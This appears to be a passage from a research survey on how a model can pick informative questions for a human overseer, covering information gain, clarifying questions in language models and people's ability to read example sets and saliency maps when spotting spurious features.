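After the overseer labels A, the program recalculates the gain from each remaining example. Two hypotheses are left, and whichever two they are, they predict the same label for B. Asking about B would therefore gain nothing, while asking about C would still gain one bit. If every question splits the remaining hypotheses evenly, it takes log₂ n yes-or-no answers to narrow n hypotheses to one, so ten questions are enough for about a thousand.

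Information gain can also produce a rule very close to DivDis's. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2026) uses it to pick the best of several finished language models when annotations are scarce. The resulting rule favours queries on which the models that could still be the best give dissimilar responses. Disagreement is therefore a good guide as long as the program measures it among the hypotheses that are still plausible. DivDis could get most of the benefit by dropping the heads that a label rules out and then re-ranking the photographs.

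Robots can use the same principle to choose which actions to show a person for feedback. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020) gives the example of a robot that has watched someone lay a table and is considering two possible rules. The stricter rule, with a probability of 0.3, requires the robot to place the plate before the bowl, while the looser one, with a probability of 0.7, requires only the bowl. The person's verdict would be uninformative if the robot placed the plate and then the bowl, which both rules allow, or placed the fork, which both forbid. Placing the bowl alone has a 0.7 probability of being acceptable, the closest to 0.5 of the available options, so the robot does that and asks whether it was acceptable.

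In simulations with one to six such queries, this method found rules closer to the true one than random actions or an equal number of additional demonstrations did. The demonstrations often made the robot confident in a wrong rule, possibly because several were similar and all fitted a rule that was too strict.

### One pretrained model instead of several hypotheses

Keeping several hypotheses takes more work than ordinary active learning, which uses one model. Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, found that a single model often selects useful examples if it has been pretrained. This is surprising because a bird classifier that has learned to rely on backgrounds should be too confident in its predictions to select the right pictures.

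Their rule, called *uncertainty sampling*, picks the inputs where the model's most probable label has the lowest probability. On the original Waterbirds pictures, where 95% of the birds appear on the matching background, they started with 40 labelled pictures and added 320 more, five at a time, retraining after each batch. Uncertainty sampling matched the final accuracy of random selection with a fifth of the labels. By the end, it was 11 points more accurate on average and 25 points more accurate on birds with a mismatched background. It had selected these birds much more often than their share of the pictures, although nothing in the data marked them as unusual.

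The saving was smaller on other tasks. Random selection needed 1.8 times as many labels as uncertainty sampling on photographs from wildlife cameras, 1.6 times as many on a task of detecting people who appeared with buildings rather than trees, and 1.3 times as many on product reviews. On tumour slides and satellite images, which look very different from the pictures used in pretraining, uncertainty sampling did no better than random selection and sometimes did worse.

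Without pretraining, uncertainty sampling brought no benefit or did harm. It selected more pictures with water in the background, whatever the bird, and so failed to concentrate on the mismatched ones. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that pretraining gives a network separate, easily readable features for birds and backgrounds, and that when the two conflict, they push the prediction in opposite directions and make it uncertain. To test this, they trained a simple linear classifier on each network's internal features to tell the four combinations of bird and background apart. It was right 40% of the time with the pretrained network and 31% with the one without pretraining, where guessing would give 25%. This supports the explanation, though a nine-point difference seems small to explain a fivefold saving.

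So the pretrained model may hold something like rival hypotheses inside a single classifier. But with 5% of the birds on the wrong background, a random starting set of 40 pictures would contain about two exceptions, enough to suggest that the label does not depend on background alone. Tamkin and colleagues found that the advantage over random selection grew as mismatched birds became rarer, down to 5%, but they did not test a starting set with none. When none of the labelled examples breaks the correlation, explicit rival hypotheses are a safer basis for choosing questions.

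### Language models that choose clarifying questions

A request to a language model can be ambiguous, just as a set of photographs can. "Remove the duplicates from this list" could mean keeping one copy of each repeated item or deleting every copy. Here the hypotheses are the candidate solutions, and the query is a question in words or a test case. DivDis ranks a fixed pool of inputs, but a language model has no such pool and has to invent its queries.

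In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) have the model generate varied solutions that fit everything the user has said, propose several questions, and work out which answer each solution implies for each question. The model then asks the question whose answers divide the solutions most evenly. This question has the highest information gain if all solutions are equally likely and each implies only one answer to each question.

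One test of the method was a ten-question version of 20 Questions, in which the model had to identify an animal. With the method, the model listed 20 possible animals at every turn and chose among five questions. It scored 0 if the right animal was missing from its guesses and up to 10 if it ranked that animal first. With GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, the method scored 6.2 after ten questions, compared with 4.9 when the model wrote a single question each turn and 5.1 when it wrote five and picked the one it thought best. With the later GPT-4o-mini, the method scored 6.8, compared with 5.5 for writing a single question and 6.6 for picking from five, so nearly all the benefit for that model came from having five questions to choose from.

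Treating the listed animals as equally likely worked better than weighting them by the model's probabilities, which lowered the scores to 4.1 and 6.0. Those probabilities were evidently a poor guide to the animal the model had to find. A model's confidence about what a user probably means could be a similarly poor guide.

In the programming tests, the model asked either whether a proposed test case was correct or what output a given input should produce. After four yes-or-no questions, these percentages of its programs passed the hidden tests.

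| Test set and model | Model writes its own question | Most even split |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (simple tasks), GPT-3.5-turbo | 70.8% | 85.6% |
| HumanEval, GPT-4o-mini | 79.6% | 81.5% |
| APPS (competition tasks), GPT-3.5-turbo | 62.4% | 71.3% |
| APPS, GPT-4o-mini | 62.9% | 75.3% |

Kobalczyk and colleagues say that the advantage shrinks as models become more capable. That is true on the simple tasks, where GPT-4o-mini had little left to gain, but the more capable model gained more on the harder tasks. Current models are much stronger than either of these models, so the size of the gain today is uncertain.

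Asking for an output generally worked better than asking for a yes or no, because an output can have many possible values, which can divide the candidate solutions into many groups. By that logic, the best question would list every candidate and ask which is right, but Kobalczyk and colleagues reject this because the user would have to examine them all.

The even-split rule also relies on each hypothesis fixing the answer. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, show what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose the model is trying to guess a famous person and considers asking whether they prefer thrash metal to death metal. The model cannot predict the answer, so the question looks informative. But it could not predict the answer even if it knew who the person was, so the reply would tell it almost nothing. The full formula for information gain deals with this by subtracting the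 uncertainty that would remain if the hypothesis were known:

IG(q) = H(answer) − average over h of H(answer, if h is true)

In their illustration, the metal question scores 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01, while "Is this person European?" scores 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80.

The correction improved accuracy in the full 20-question game. GPT-4o identified 86% of celebrities with the complete formula, 64% without the subtracted term, and 45% when it simply wrote its own questions. For animals, the figures were 93%, 88% and 45%. Discarding candidates that contradicted earlier answers was just as important. When the researchers removed that step and relied on the model to keep track of the conversation, success on animals fell from 93% to 25%.

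Two papers from 2026 change how a model updates on the user's reply and how it chooses a question. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, a language model lists several interpretations of an ambiguous question and scores the user's reply from 0 to 10 for consistency with each. It uses those scores to reweight the interpretations, so one awkward reply need not eliminate any. *CLAIM* measures uncertainty in the final answers instead. Several language models answer the user's query, a program groups answers that mean the same thing, and the best clarifying question is the one that leaves the answers least scattered across groups.

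Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Choose, Don't Label*, include the overseer's effort in the choice. Their program, Socrates, writes multiple-choice questions to find out which of many candidate programs a user wants. It looks for a question with a high value of

1 − (largest share of candidates that any one answer leaves) − λ × (complexity of the question)

where λ sets how much simplicity is worth. In their example, Alice wants to blur every face in her photographs except her own. She has edited one picture, but the result also fits programs that spare smiling faces, blonde faces or the leftmost face. Socrates describes an imaginary photograph of Alice and two other people and asks which faces should stay clear. Each of the four programs implies a different option, so a single answer separates them, where yes-or-no labels would take at least two.

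Socrates found the intended program in all 157 tasks, which had an average of 390 candidate programs each. Three earlier methods that ask users to label examples succeeded on 76% to 86% of the tasks they attempted. They failed mostly because they could ask only about a fixed set of inputs, and several different programs behaved identically on all of them. DivDis has the same limit because it compares its heads only on the target photographs.

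### Who answered the questions

Nearly all of these results come from experiments in which no person answered anything.

| Experiment | Source of the answers |
|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, images | Labels stored with the dataset |
| Tamkin and colleagues, images and reviews | Labels stored with the dataset |
| Kobalczyk and colleagues, animals | GPT-4o-mini, which knew the animal |
| Kobalczyk and colleagues, programming | A correct program, which the researchers ran on each query |
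| Choudhury and colleagues, guessing game and film tastes | A language model that knew the target or played a user |
| *CLAIM*, choice of question | A simulated user |
| Barnaby and colleagues, 157 tasks | A program that always answered correctly |
| Barnaby and colleagues, user study | 18 computer science students |
| Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, simulation | A program that applied the true rule |
| Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, table laying | 27 people |

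In the table-laying study, each person gave two demonstrations and judged three performances that the robot had chosen. The robot then laid the table correctly in every test. It had identified the exact rule as the most likely one for 14 of the 21 people who taught the simpler task, and for 2 of the 6 who taught a task with optional objects. The researchers had told everyone what the finished table should look like. Nobody judged randomly chosen performances for comparison, so the evidence that choosing queries carefully helps comes from the simulation.

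Barnaby and colleagues compared two kinds of question. Students read a description of each task and saw an example before answering. They chose the right option in 88.5% of the multiple-choice questions, but gave the right output for only 64.1% of the examples that the earlier methods had selected. On image editing, the figures were 88.2% and 57.9%. The selected examples helped a program compare hypotheses, but they could be photographs crowded with people and objects, and the students often overlooked some or mistook one for another.

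## Can people answer when the question is a set of examples?

An example that perfectly separates two hypotheses is of limited use if people often answer it incorrectly, as the students in the study by Barnaby and colleagues did.

A question made of examples can take two forms. In the first, the overseer labels a single disagreement example, such as a cow on sand. They only need to recognise a cow and know that they meant the animal. In the second, the model shows them a set of examples that one of its rules treats alike, and they have to work out what the examples have in common. The model faced the same problem with its training data, and the overseer can settle on the wrong rule for the same reason.

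### When disagreement leads to bad examples

A picture of a cow on sand is easy to label, but a program that searches for disagreement will also find blurred pictures, odd examples and inputs that have little to do with the task. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) found in *Mind Your Outliers!* that such examples can eliminate the benefit of choosing questions carefully.

They compared random selection with eight active learning methods on visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a picture. The methods included uncertainty sampling and BALD, which selects examples on which versions of one network, each with different parts switched off at random, disagree. Across five models and four datasets, no method was reliably better than random selection, and some were worse. Neither starting with more labelled data nor restricting the task to 20 possible answers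 changed this.

To find out why, the researchers trained a model on all the data and recorded how much probability it gave to the correct answer during training. For 25% to 30% of the examples, that probability started low and stayed low. The active learning methods picked many of these unlearnable examples early and concentrated on easier ones only when few of these were left. Random selection picked them only in proportion to their share of the data.

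Karamcheti and colleagues call them *collective outliers*, because they form groups whose members differ from the rest of the data in the same way. In one dataset, they were questions that required the model to read text in the picture ("What is the first word on the black car?") or to know something the picture doesn't show, such as what the symbol on a car's hood stands for. In another, they were questions with several right answers, such as what is on a shelf that holds many objects, or questions that required several steps of reasoning.

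The selection methods favour pictures that require reading, even when the model can't read. Such a model gives every possible word a low probability, so uncertainty sampling selects the picture. BALD compares versions of the network with different parts switched off, and these versions make different guesses. Although BALD uses the full formula for information gain, it still selects the picture if the versions guess with some confidence, even though none of them can read. Methods that look for variety select the picture because it is unlike those already labelled. Since the model still can't read after it has seen the label, the next picture of this kind scores just as highly.

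When the researchers removed the half of the examples that scored lowest on a measure of learnability, active learning became two to three times as label-efficient as random selection. Removing a quarter helped less, and a tenth less still. This confirms the diagnosis, but it isn't a practical remedy. The researchers had to train on labels for the entire dataset to find the outliers, and active learning is meant to avoid collecting all those labels.

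The datasets supplied all the answers, so the experiment doesn't measure how well people would have done. People would have found some of the outliers easy, since almost anyone can read a word on a car. But the question about the shelf has no single right answer, and two careful people could answer it differently.

A model that only has to choose between finished classifiers is less exposed to this problem, but it can still choose the wrong one. Suppose two heads disagree about a photograph of fog because both outputs are effectively random. A correct label then supports the wrong head half the time. If 8 of 16 disagreement examples are like this, and the intended head is right about the other 8, it should still match about 12 labels to the wrong head's 4. If 14 of the 16 are like this, the wrong head matches more labels about one time in five and ties almost as often, even though the overseer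 has labelled everything correctly.

### Working out a rule from labelled sentences

In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) put people in the position of the learner. Their test, AmbiBench, consists of sentences with two features, either of which could determine the label. For example, "The researcher is in the museum" has a human subject and an indoor location. Each of 96 people labelled 20 sentences X or Y, one at a time, and saw the correct answer after each. They weren't told what the labels stood for, so they had to work out which feature mattered from the answers. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

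The researchers compared people with an ideal Bayesian learner, which always answers correctly once the examples rule out one of the two features. The features varied independently, so each sentence after the first had an even chance of ruling one out. The ideal learner would identify the right feature about 94% of the time after five labelled sentences, and more than 99% after ten.

People did considerably worse than that. Their learning curve was comparable to those of two language models of the time, Jurassic-1 Jumbo and OpenAI's curie, and significantly below that of OpenAI's text-davinci-002. Carelessness is probably not the main reason. Most participants spent four to eight minutes on the task and did not appear to be guessing at random, and many left thoughtful comments. Some may still have got tired or distracted.

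A more likely reason is that the ideal learner had the unfair advantage of knowing the two candidate features in advance. A person looking at the same sentences might consider their length, their first letter, or whether the researcher is likely to be in a museum. An overseer who has to interpret a set of examples without hints is in the same position.

Naming the feature removed most of the difficulty. In a separate test, people saw two labelled sentences that fitted both rules, then had to label a third for which the rules gave different labels. When the instruction named the feature, they made no mistakes on five of the six features. With the name blanked out, they scored about 50%, as expected when both examples fit either rule.

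The one exception was a label that depended on whether the sentence contained a negation, such as "is not", which everyone got right without being told. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation is especially salient to people. These scores come from few answers, since only 33 people took the version with the named feature and each answered one question. But the exception points to a risk for an overseer, because people who look at an ambiguous set of examples don't consider all the rules that fit. They probably see the most salient rule first, and the model may use a different one.

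### Matching a picture to a set

People do much better when they only have to decide whether a new picture belongs with a set. The best evidence comes from studies of the detectors inside image networks. Each detector, often called a unit or feature map, responds to some pattern in the picture, typically a colour or texture in the early layers and sometimes part of an object in later ones.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people nine images that activated a detector strongly and nine that activated it weakly. Participants then had to choose which of two new photographs activated the detector strongly. Depending on the condition, the reference images were either ordinary photographs or synthetic images, which a program made by starting from random noise and adjusting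 the pixels until the detector responded as strongly (or as weakly) as possible. Many researchers had expected synthetic images to be more informative because they could isolate the pattern the detector responds to from everything that usually appears alongside it.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the test on nine networks with more than 1,900 crowd workers. An earlier follow-up, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), used a harder task. People saw two copies of one photograph, each with a plain square covering a different part, and had to choose the copy that activated the detector more strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time in all of these tests.

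| Test | Reference images | Accuracy with photographs | Accuracy with synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment (10 people) | 9 strong, 9 weak | 92% | 82% |
| Second experiment (23 people) | 9 strong, 9 weak | 91% | 72% |
| Second experiment | 1 strong | 73% | 64% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023, nine networks | 9 strong, 9 weak | About 80% | Lower |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021, covered photographs (50 people per condition) | 9 strong | About 67% | About 67% |

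Ordinary photographs were at least as good as synthetic images in every test, and usually better. In the first experiment, people also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Expertise made no significant difference, which is encouraging for asking such questions of people who know nothing about neural networks.

People's scores depended heavily on the number and kind of reference images. With a single photograph, they scored 73% and could rarely be sure which of its properties counted. Adding either strong or weak examples tended to help, and three participants said the weak ones had been important to their decisions. To explain one of its rules to an overseer, a model should therefore show examples that the rule rejects as well as examples that it accepts.

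However, 92% is close to an upper limit, because Borowski and colleagues deliberately made the choice easy by taking the two new photographs from opposite extremes of the detector's range. When Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used less extreme photographs, accuracy fell dramatically. Newer and larger networks were no easier to understand, and the most recent types were harder to understand than GoogLeNet, which is almost a decade older. An overseer who has seen the most typical examples of a rule may therefore have a poor idea of how it handles ordinary inputs, including those where it differs from its rival.

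Matching also requires less understanding than it seems to, because people can evidently sense that a picture belongs with a set without being able to explain why. When Borowski and colleagues looked at the difficult detectors afterwards, they were often surprised that people had picked the right photograph, and couldn't work out how people had done it. An overseer needs to do more than match, because they have to decide whether the shared property is the one they meant.

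The test with covered photographs shows that examples can leave unclear which part of an image a detector responds to. If nine reference photographs all show dogs' faces, anyone can pick out a tenth, but the detector might respond to the whole face or only to the eyes, and the photographs fit both. People who saw no reference images scored 60%, perhaps because they guessed that the main object in the picture mattered. Reference images raised this only to between 66% and 68%. Blurring everything in the reference photographs except the most important patch did not help, and the two researchers who took the test scored in the same range as the crowd workers.

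The tank problem also arises when a model uses examples to ask its question. If the model illustrates its rule with nine photographs of tanks in bright sunshine, the overseer will recognise the set at once and approve it, but they can't tell from the photographs whether the rule depends on the tanks or the sunshine.

### Describing what a set has in common

Putting the shared property into words is harder still. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this with *slice discovery* tools, which group inputs that a model often gets wrong so that a person can see what kind of input causes errors. A developer of self-driving cars, for instance, might conclude from such a group that the model misses stop signs in snow.

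Fifteen computer science students looked at groups of 20 photographs in which a model had often failed to detect an object such as a train or a giraffe. They described each group in words, and the researchers then tested each description on other photographs that matched it. A description counted as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than its accuracy for that object in general. An open question like this has no chance level, so some of the groups were random collections of the model's errors, included for comparison.

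The researchers could test 136 of the descriptions. Among these, 73% of the descriptions of groups made by a tool called Domino were correct, compared with 49% for groups made by another tool, PlaneSpot, and 35% for the random errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. Since the students also described random errors correctly about a third of the time, Domino's 73% overstates how much the grouping contributed.

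The students had no good way of telling which of their descriptions were correct. They marked the photographs that fitted each description, but descriptions that fitted nearly the whole group were no more likely to be correct than descriptions overall. Among those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all the descriptions for groups made by the two tools.

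Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the tools look for errors. Suppose a model detects most stop signs in snow but misses a few. A tool can gather the few failures into one group, and anyone who looks at it will blame the snow, because the group leaves out the snowy stop signs that the model detected. Several students asked to see more photographs to check their guesses, and the researchers suggest that future tools should look for examples that contradict the user's description.

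People also disagreed with one another. Three students described each group, and all three descriptions were equivalent for only 25% of the groups the tools had made. They agreed, for example, that the model had trouble with broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the groups, all three descriptions were different. If three overseers interpreted the same set for a model, they could easily approve three different rules.

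Two studies from 2025 used other tests of whether people can see what a set of examples has in common. De Santis, Bich and colleagues, in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, built a network that learns its own collection of visual properties, or concepts, and classifies pictures by them. To compare it with an earlier method, BotCL, they had 72 people each answer 18 questions of three kinds.

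- *Find the intruder.* People saw five images, four of which represented the same concept, and picked out the other one. A random pick would be right 20% of the time. Accuracy was up to 25 points higher for the new network's concepts than for BotCL's.
- *Complete the set.* People saw four images of a concept and chose another that belonged with them from a list with one correct option. The difference was as large as 64 points, which means that people chose correctly at least 64% of the time with the new concepts and at most 36% of the time with BotCL's.
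- *Name the concept.* People described a set in one or two words. A language model then measured how similar their answers were in meaning, and the new network's concepts scored up to 0.35 higher.

These differences show that some sets are far easier to interpret than others, so poor results with one method don't mean people are bad at the task in general. But the tests measure whether a set looks coherent to people, and Johnson and colleagues found that a coherent set can still mislead them. People can do well on the naming test by agreeing on a name, whether or not it describes what the network uses.

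Another weakness of finding the intruder is that people can do it with the wrong concept in mind. In one of the study's questions, the correct answer was the only bird among the five images and also the only black animal. Someone who thought the concept was "mammals" and someone who thought it was "animals that aren't black" would both have answered correctly. To tell them apart, the question would have needed a black mammal or a bird of another colour.

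In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) asked 38 volunteers to rate, on a five-point scale, how interpretable sets of ten images were. Some people saw only the images, while others also saw which parts had activated the concept. Highlighting those parts raised ratings for concepts from the network's early layers by about half a point on average. The increase was much larger for a few concepts that are hard to spot in whole photographs, such as "background" (3 points) and upward curves (2.5 points).

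The improvement is plausible, because nobody looking at a photograph of a dog on a lawn thinks of "background" until something draws their attention away from the dog. But part of it may be an artefact of how the concepts were chosen. The published comparison covers concepts that had scored 2.5 or less without highlighting, and items chosen for their low scores tend to score higher when other people rate them. Ratings also have no correct answer, so the study shows only that people felt they understood the sets better. In Johnson's study, students found the groups from both tools easier to describe than random errors, but only one tool led to significantly more correct descriptions.

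### Which example questions work

People answer questions about examples well when they judge one clear case, or match an obvious case to a set that comes with contrasting examples. They do much worse when they have to infer the rule behind a set, say which part of a picture matters, or describe the set in words that would hold for new pictures. This is largely because an overseer who is shown a set has to find the rule, and several rules usually fit. When the overseer only labels an example, the program finds the rule.

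A developer could check an overseer's interpretation by asking them to sort a few new pictures the way the model would. The likely interpretations would have to sort these pictures differently, so the set would include a dark tank and a bright forest. But these are disagreement examples, and if the developer only wants to choose between the two rules, the overseer might as well label the pictures by the feature they meant.

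Sets of examples are more useful when the hypotheses may not include the intended rule, because an overseer who sees what each rule accepts and rejects has a chance to object to all of them. For this purpose, the sets should include ordinary cases as well as extreme ones, and cases that have only one of two properties that usually occur together.

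## Can people spot the wrong feature in a saliency map?

A set of sunny tank photographs can leave it unclear whether a model's rule depends on the tank or the sunshine, but a saliency map of just one photograph might show which. Lee and colleagues used a saliency map of a single image to choose between their digit and vehicle heads.

For this to work, the overseer has to notice when a saliency map marks the wrong feature. People did this well in some studies and barely managed it in others. The studies differed in which features people had to find, how much they knew beforehand, and what question they had to answer.

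### How a program makes the map

The simplest kind is a *gradient map*. The classifier gives a picture a score F for the label "tank", and the program calculates how much that score would change if each pixel changed slightly. The value for pixel j is

|∂F/∂xⱼ|

and the program draws large values as bright points. SmoothGrad, a popular variant, adds random noise to the picture many times and averages the resulting gradients. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients as the picture fades in from black, then multiplies each pixel's total by the pixel's own value.

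Grad-CAM is the most common method in experiments with people. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, found it in 57% of 68 such studies. It uses the last convolutional layer of an image network, which produces a stack of coarse grids. Each grid Aₖ records where in the picture some learned pattern k appears. The program computes

αₖ = average of ∂F/∂Aₖ over all positions in the grid

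map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)

where αₖ measures how much more of pattern k would raise the score. It then stretches the result to the size of the picture. A gradient map is often a scatter of points, while a Grad-CAM map is usually a soft blob over one area.

All of these maps show where something matters, so they are poorly suited to a feature that has no particular location. Suppose a classifier's score is the average brightness of a picture's N pixels. The gradient is 1/N at every pixel, so the gradient map is a uniform grey. Integrated Gradients gives each pixel its own brightness divided by N, so its map is a dim copy of the photograph, including any tank in it. Both maps describe the classifier correctly, but neither would make an overseer think of brightness.

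### Snow behind the wolves

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) provides the best-known evidence that people can use such explanations. The researchers trained a classifier on photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Their method, LIME, hides patches of a picture and identifies which ones mattered from how the predictions change. They asked 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart.

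| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

That is a large change, but nearly half of the students had thought of snow before they saw any explanation, probably because they had already seen ten of the classifier's predictions. Two of these were wrong, with a husky on snow labeled a wolf and a wolf without snow labeled a husky. Those two pictures are disagreement examples, so they were a strong hint. The same students also answered both times, so some might have changed their minds on a second look even without an explanation.

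Lee and colleagues had an even easier choice, because they knew which feature they wanted and the two features were in separate parts of the image. They point out that a program could make the same comparison wherever someone has already drawn boxes or outlines around the relevant objects, so a person wouldn't need to read the map.

### A hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied a less favourable situation. They imagined an engineer who receives a finished model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. The model relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image, and nobody has told the engineer about the tag.

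To create such models, the researchers planted one of three signals in the training images of a single class: a small text tag, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. They used X-rays of hands sorted into five stages of bone age, X-rays of knees graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag "MGH" appeared on every image in the pre-puberty stage.

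They then checked whether each model depended on its signal. They took images that lacked the signal and that the model had put in another class, added the signal, and measured what percentage switched to the signal's class. They called a model spurious if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every signal and every class.

This let them compare maps from models whose behaviour they knew. They scored each pair of maps on a standard index of visual similarity, on which two unrelated photographs score below 0.005. They counted 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They made three main comparisons.

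- The *known-signal* measure takes an image that contains the signal. It compares the spurious model's map with an ideal map that marks only the signal, so a high score is good.
- The *cause-for-concern* measure takes an image without the signal and compares the maps of the spurious model and the normal model. This is what an engineer sees who doesn't know which images to inspect. If the two maps are alike, nothing will alert the engineer.
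- The *false-alarm* measure takes an image with the signal and again compares the maps of the two models. If they are alike, a normal model looks as though it depends on the signal.

These are the scores for the hand X-rays with two of the four methods tested. Guided Backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative values as it works backwards through the network.

| Measure | Tag, SmoothGrad | Tag, Guided Backpropagation | Blur, SmoothGrad | Blur, Guided Backpropagation |
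|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

Someone who already suspects the tag can therefore check for it fairly well if they choose an image with a tag and ask for the map of the right class. The same check fails for blur, even when the person knows about it.

The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown signal, but 0.39 is only weak similarity on their scale, so the two models' maps of ordinary X-rays did differ. However, an engineer with only one model has no second map to compare, and if an image has no tag, its map cannot mark one.

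A highlighted tag is weak evidence that a model uses the tag, because the maps also highlighted it when the model ignored it. On tagged hand X-rays, the normal model's SmoothGrad maps scored 0.53 for similarity to the ideal tag-only map, not far below the spurious model's 0.66. On the dog photographs, plain gradient maps scored slightly higher for the normal model (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71), even though the normal model did not use the tag. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier findings that the gradients of ordinarily trained networks may not reflect the features their predictions depend on.

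### Two other kinds of explanation

Adebayo and colleagues ran the same tests on two alternatives to saliency maps. One was TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. TCAV finds the direction in the network's internal features that separates those images from others, then calculates how the class score changes along that direction. The researchers supplied the planted signals and six clinical concepts, such as the wrist and particular finger joints.

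TCAV detected the models' dependence on the tag or the stripes when the researchers tested those as concepts, but it failed to detect blur. It raised fewer false alarms than the saliency maps. When the researchers tested only the six clinical concepts, however, the results for normal and spurious models did not differ significantly. Users won't test for the tag unless they think of it. Programs can propose concepts by cutting images into segments, but in the researchers' trial this isolated the tag in only a quarter of the images and did not work for stripes or blur.

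The other alternative ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. If the user asks about a tagged X-ray, a spurious model's most influential training images mostly carry tags too, which is a useful clue. But if the user doesn't notice the tags, the result can be falsely reassuring. A common test of such rankings is whether the top images belong to the same class as the image the user asked about. Spurious models did better on this test than normal ones because all the tagged images came from one class.

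### How 200 people rated the models

Similarity scores don't measure how people interpret the maps, so Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Participants saw the classifier's predictions with SmoothGrad maps, TCAV results, influential training images or no explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend it, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group, but not the other, that the model might rely on spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

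| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People who were not warned did not conclusively reject the spurious model, whichever explanation they saw. The explanations lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. Among people who were warned, only those who saw TCAV results rejected it. Those who saw saliency maps still gave it a 3.

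These results are a little more encouraging for an overseer who is choosing between two hypotheses. People with SmoothGrad maps gave the normal model a 4 and the spurious one a 3, whether or not they had been warned. That is a failure if the task is to reject a bad model, but choosing between two models only requires rating the better one higher. A one-point difference is fragile, though. People who were warned but saw no explanation gave the normal model a 3 and the spurious one a 4.

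In an earlier trial, *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), Chu, Roy and Andreas asked people to guess the ages of faces with a model's help. Some people saw accurate maps from a good model, others saw maps from a model trained on data with spurious correlations, and others random maps. None of the maps significantly changed how accurate people were, how much they trusted the predictions, or how well they understood the model, so people evidently did not treat the faulty model's maps as a warning.

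### Tasks on which maps helped

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, used images of huskies and wolves again and found that saliency maps clearly helped people predict the classifier's answers. Predicting the answers is a stricter test than saying whether they trust the classifier. The researchers recruited 1,150 people online and, after screening, analysed results from about 240 on each of three tasks.

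Each person saw 15 training pictures in three batches of five. Every picture came with the classifier's prediction and, in most groups, a saliency map. After each batch, people predicted the classifier's answers for seven new pictures, without maps. The classifier got half of the husky and wolf pictures shown wrong, so anyone who simply named the animal would score 50%.

The other tasks used two families of leaves that a layperson can't tell apart by shape, and two species of fox that a standard network often confuses. One comparison group saw maps that marked eye-catching areas of the picture and did not depend on the classifier. The table shows how often people predicted correctly after the last batch.

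| Map during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Plain gradient | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

Grad-CAM worked best on the biased classifier, and SmoothGrad also helped significantly. On the leaves, the significant improvements over the three batches came from gradient methods, including the plain gradient map. No method helped on the foxes.

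Colin and colleagues think the maps failed on the foxes because a map marks a region without showing which feature of it the classifier uses. If a map marks the ears, the classifier might be using their width, their outline or their colour. To test this, the researchers measured how similar the marked regions looked in the two classes. The more similar they looked, the less the maps helped, and on the foxes they looked very similar with every method. The maps' scores on a standard accuracy test did not predict whether people would find them useful.

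An overseer will have the same problem whenever the intended and spurious features are in the same place. For example, a classifier that uses a bird's colour and one that uses its shape should both produce maps that highlight the bird.

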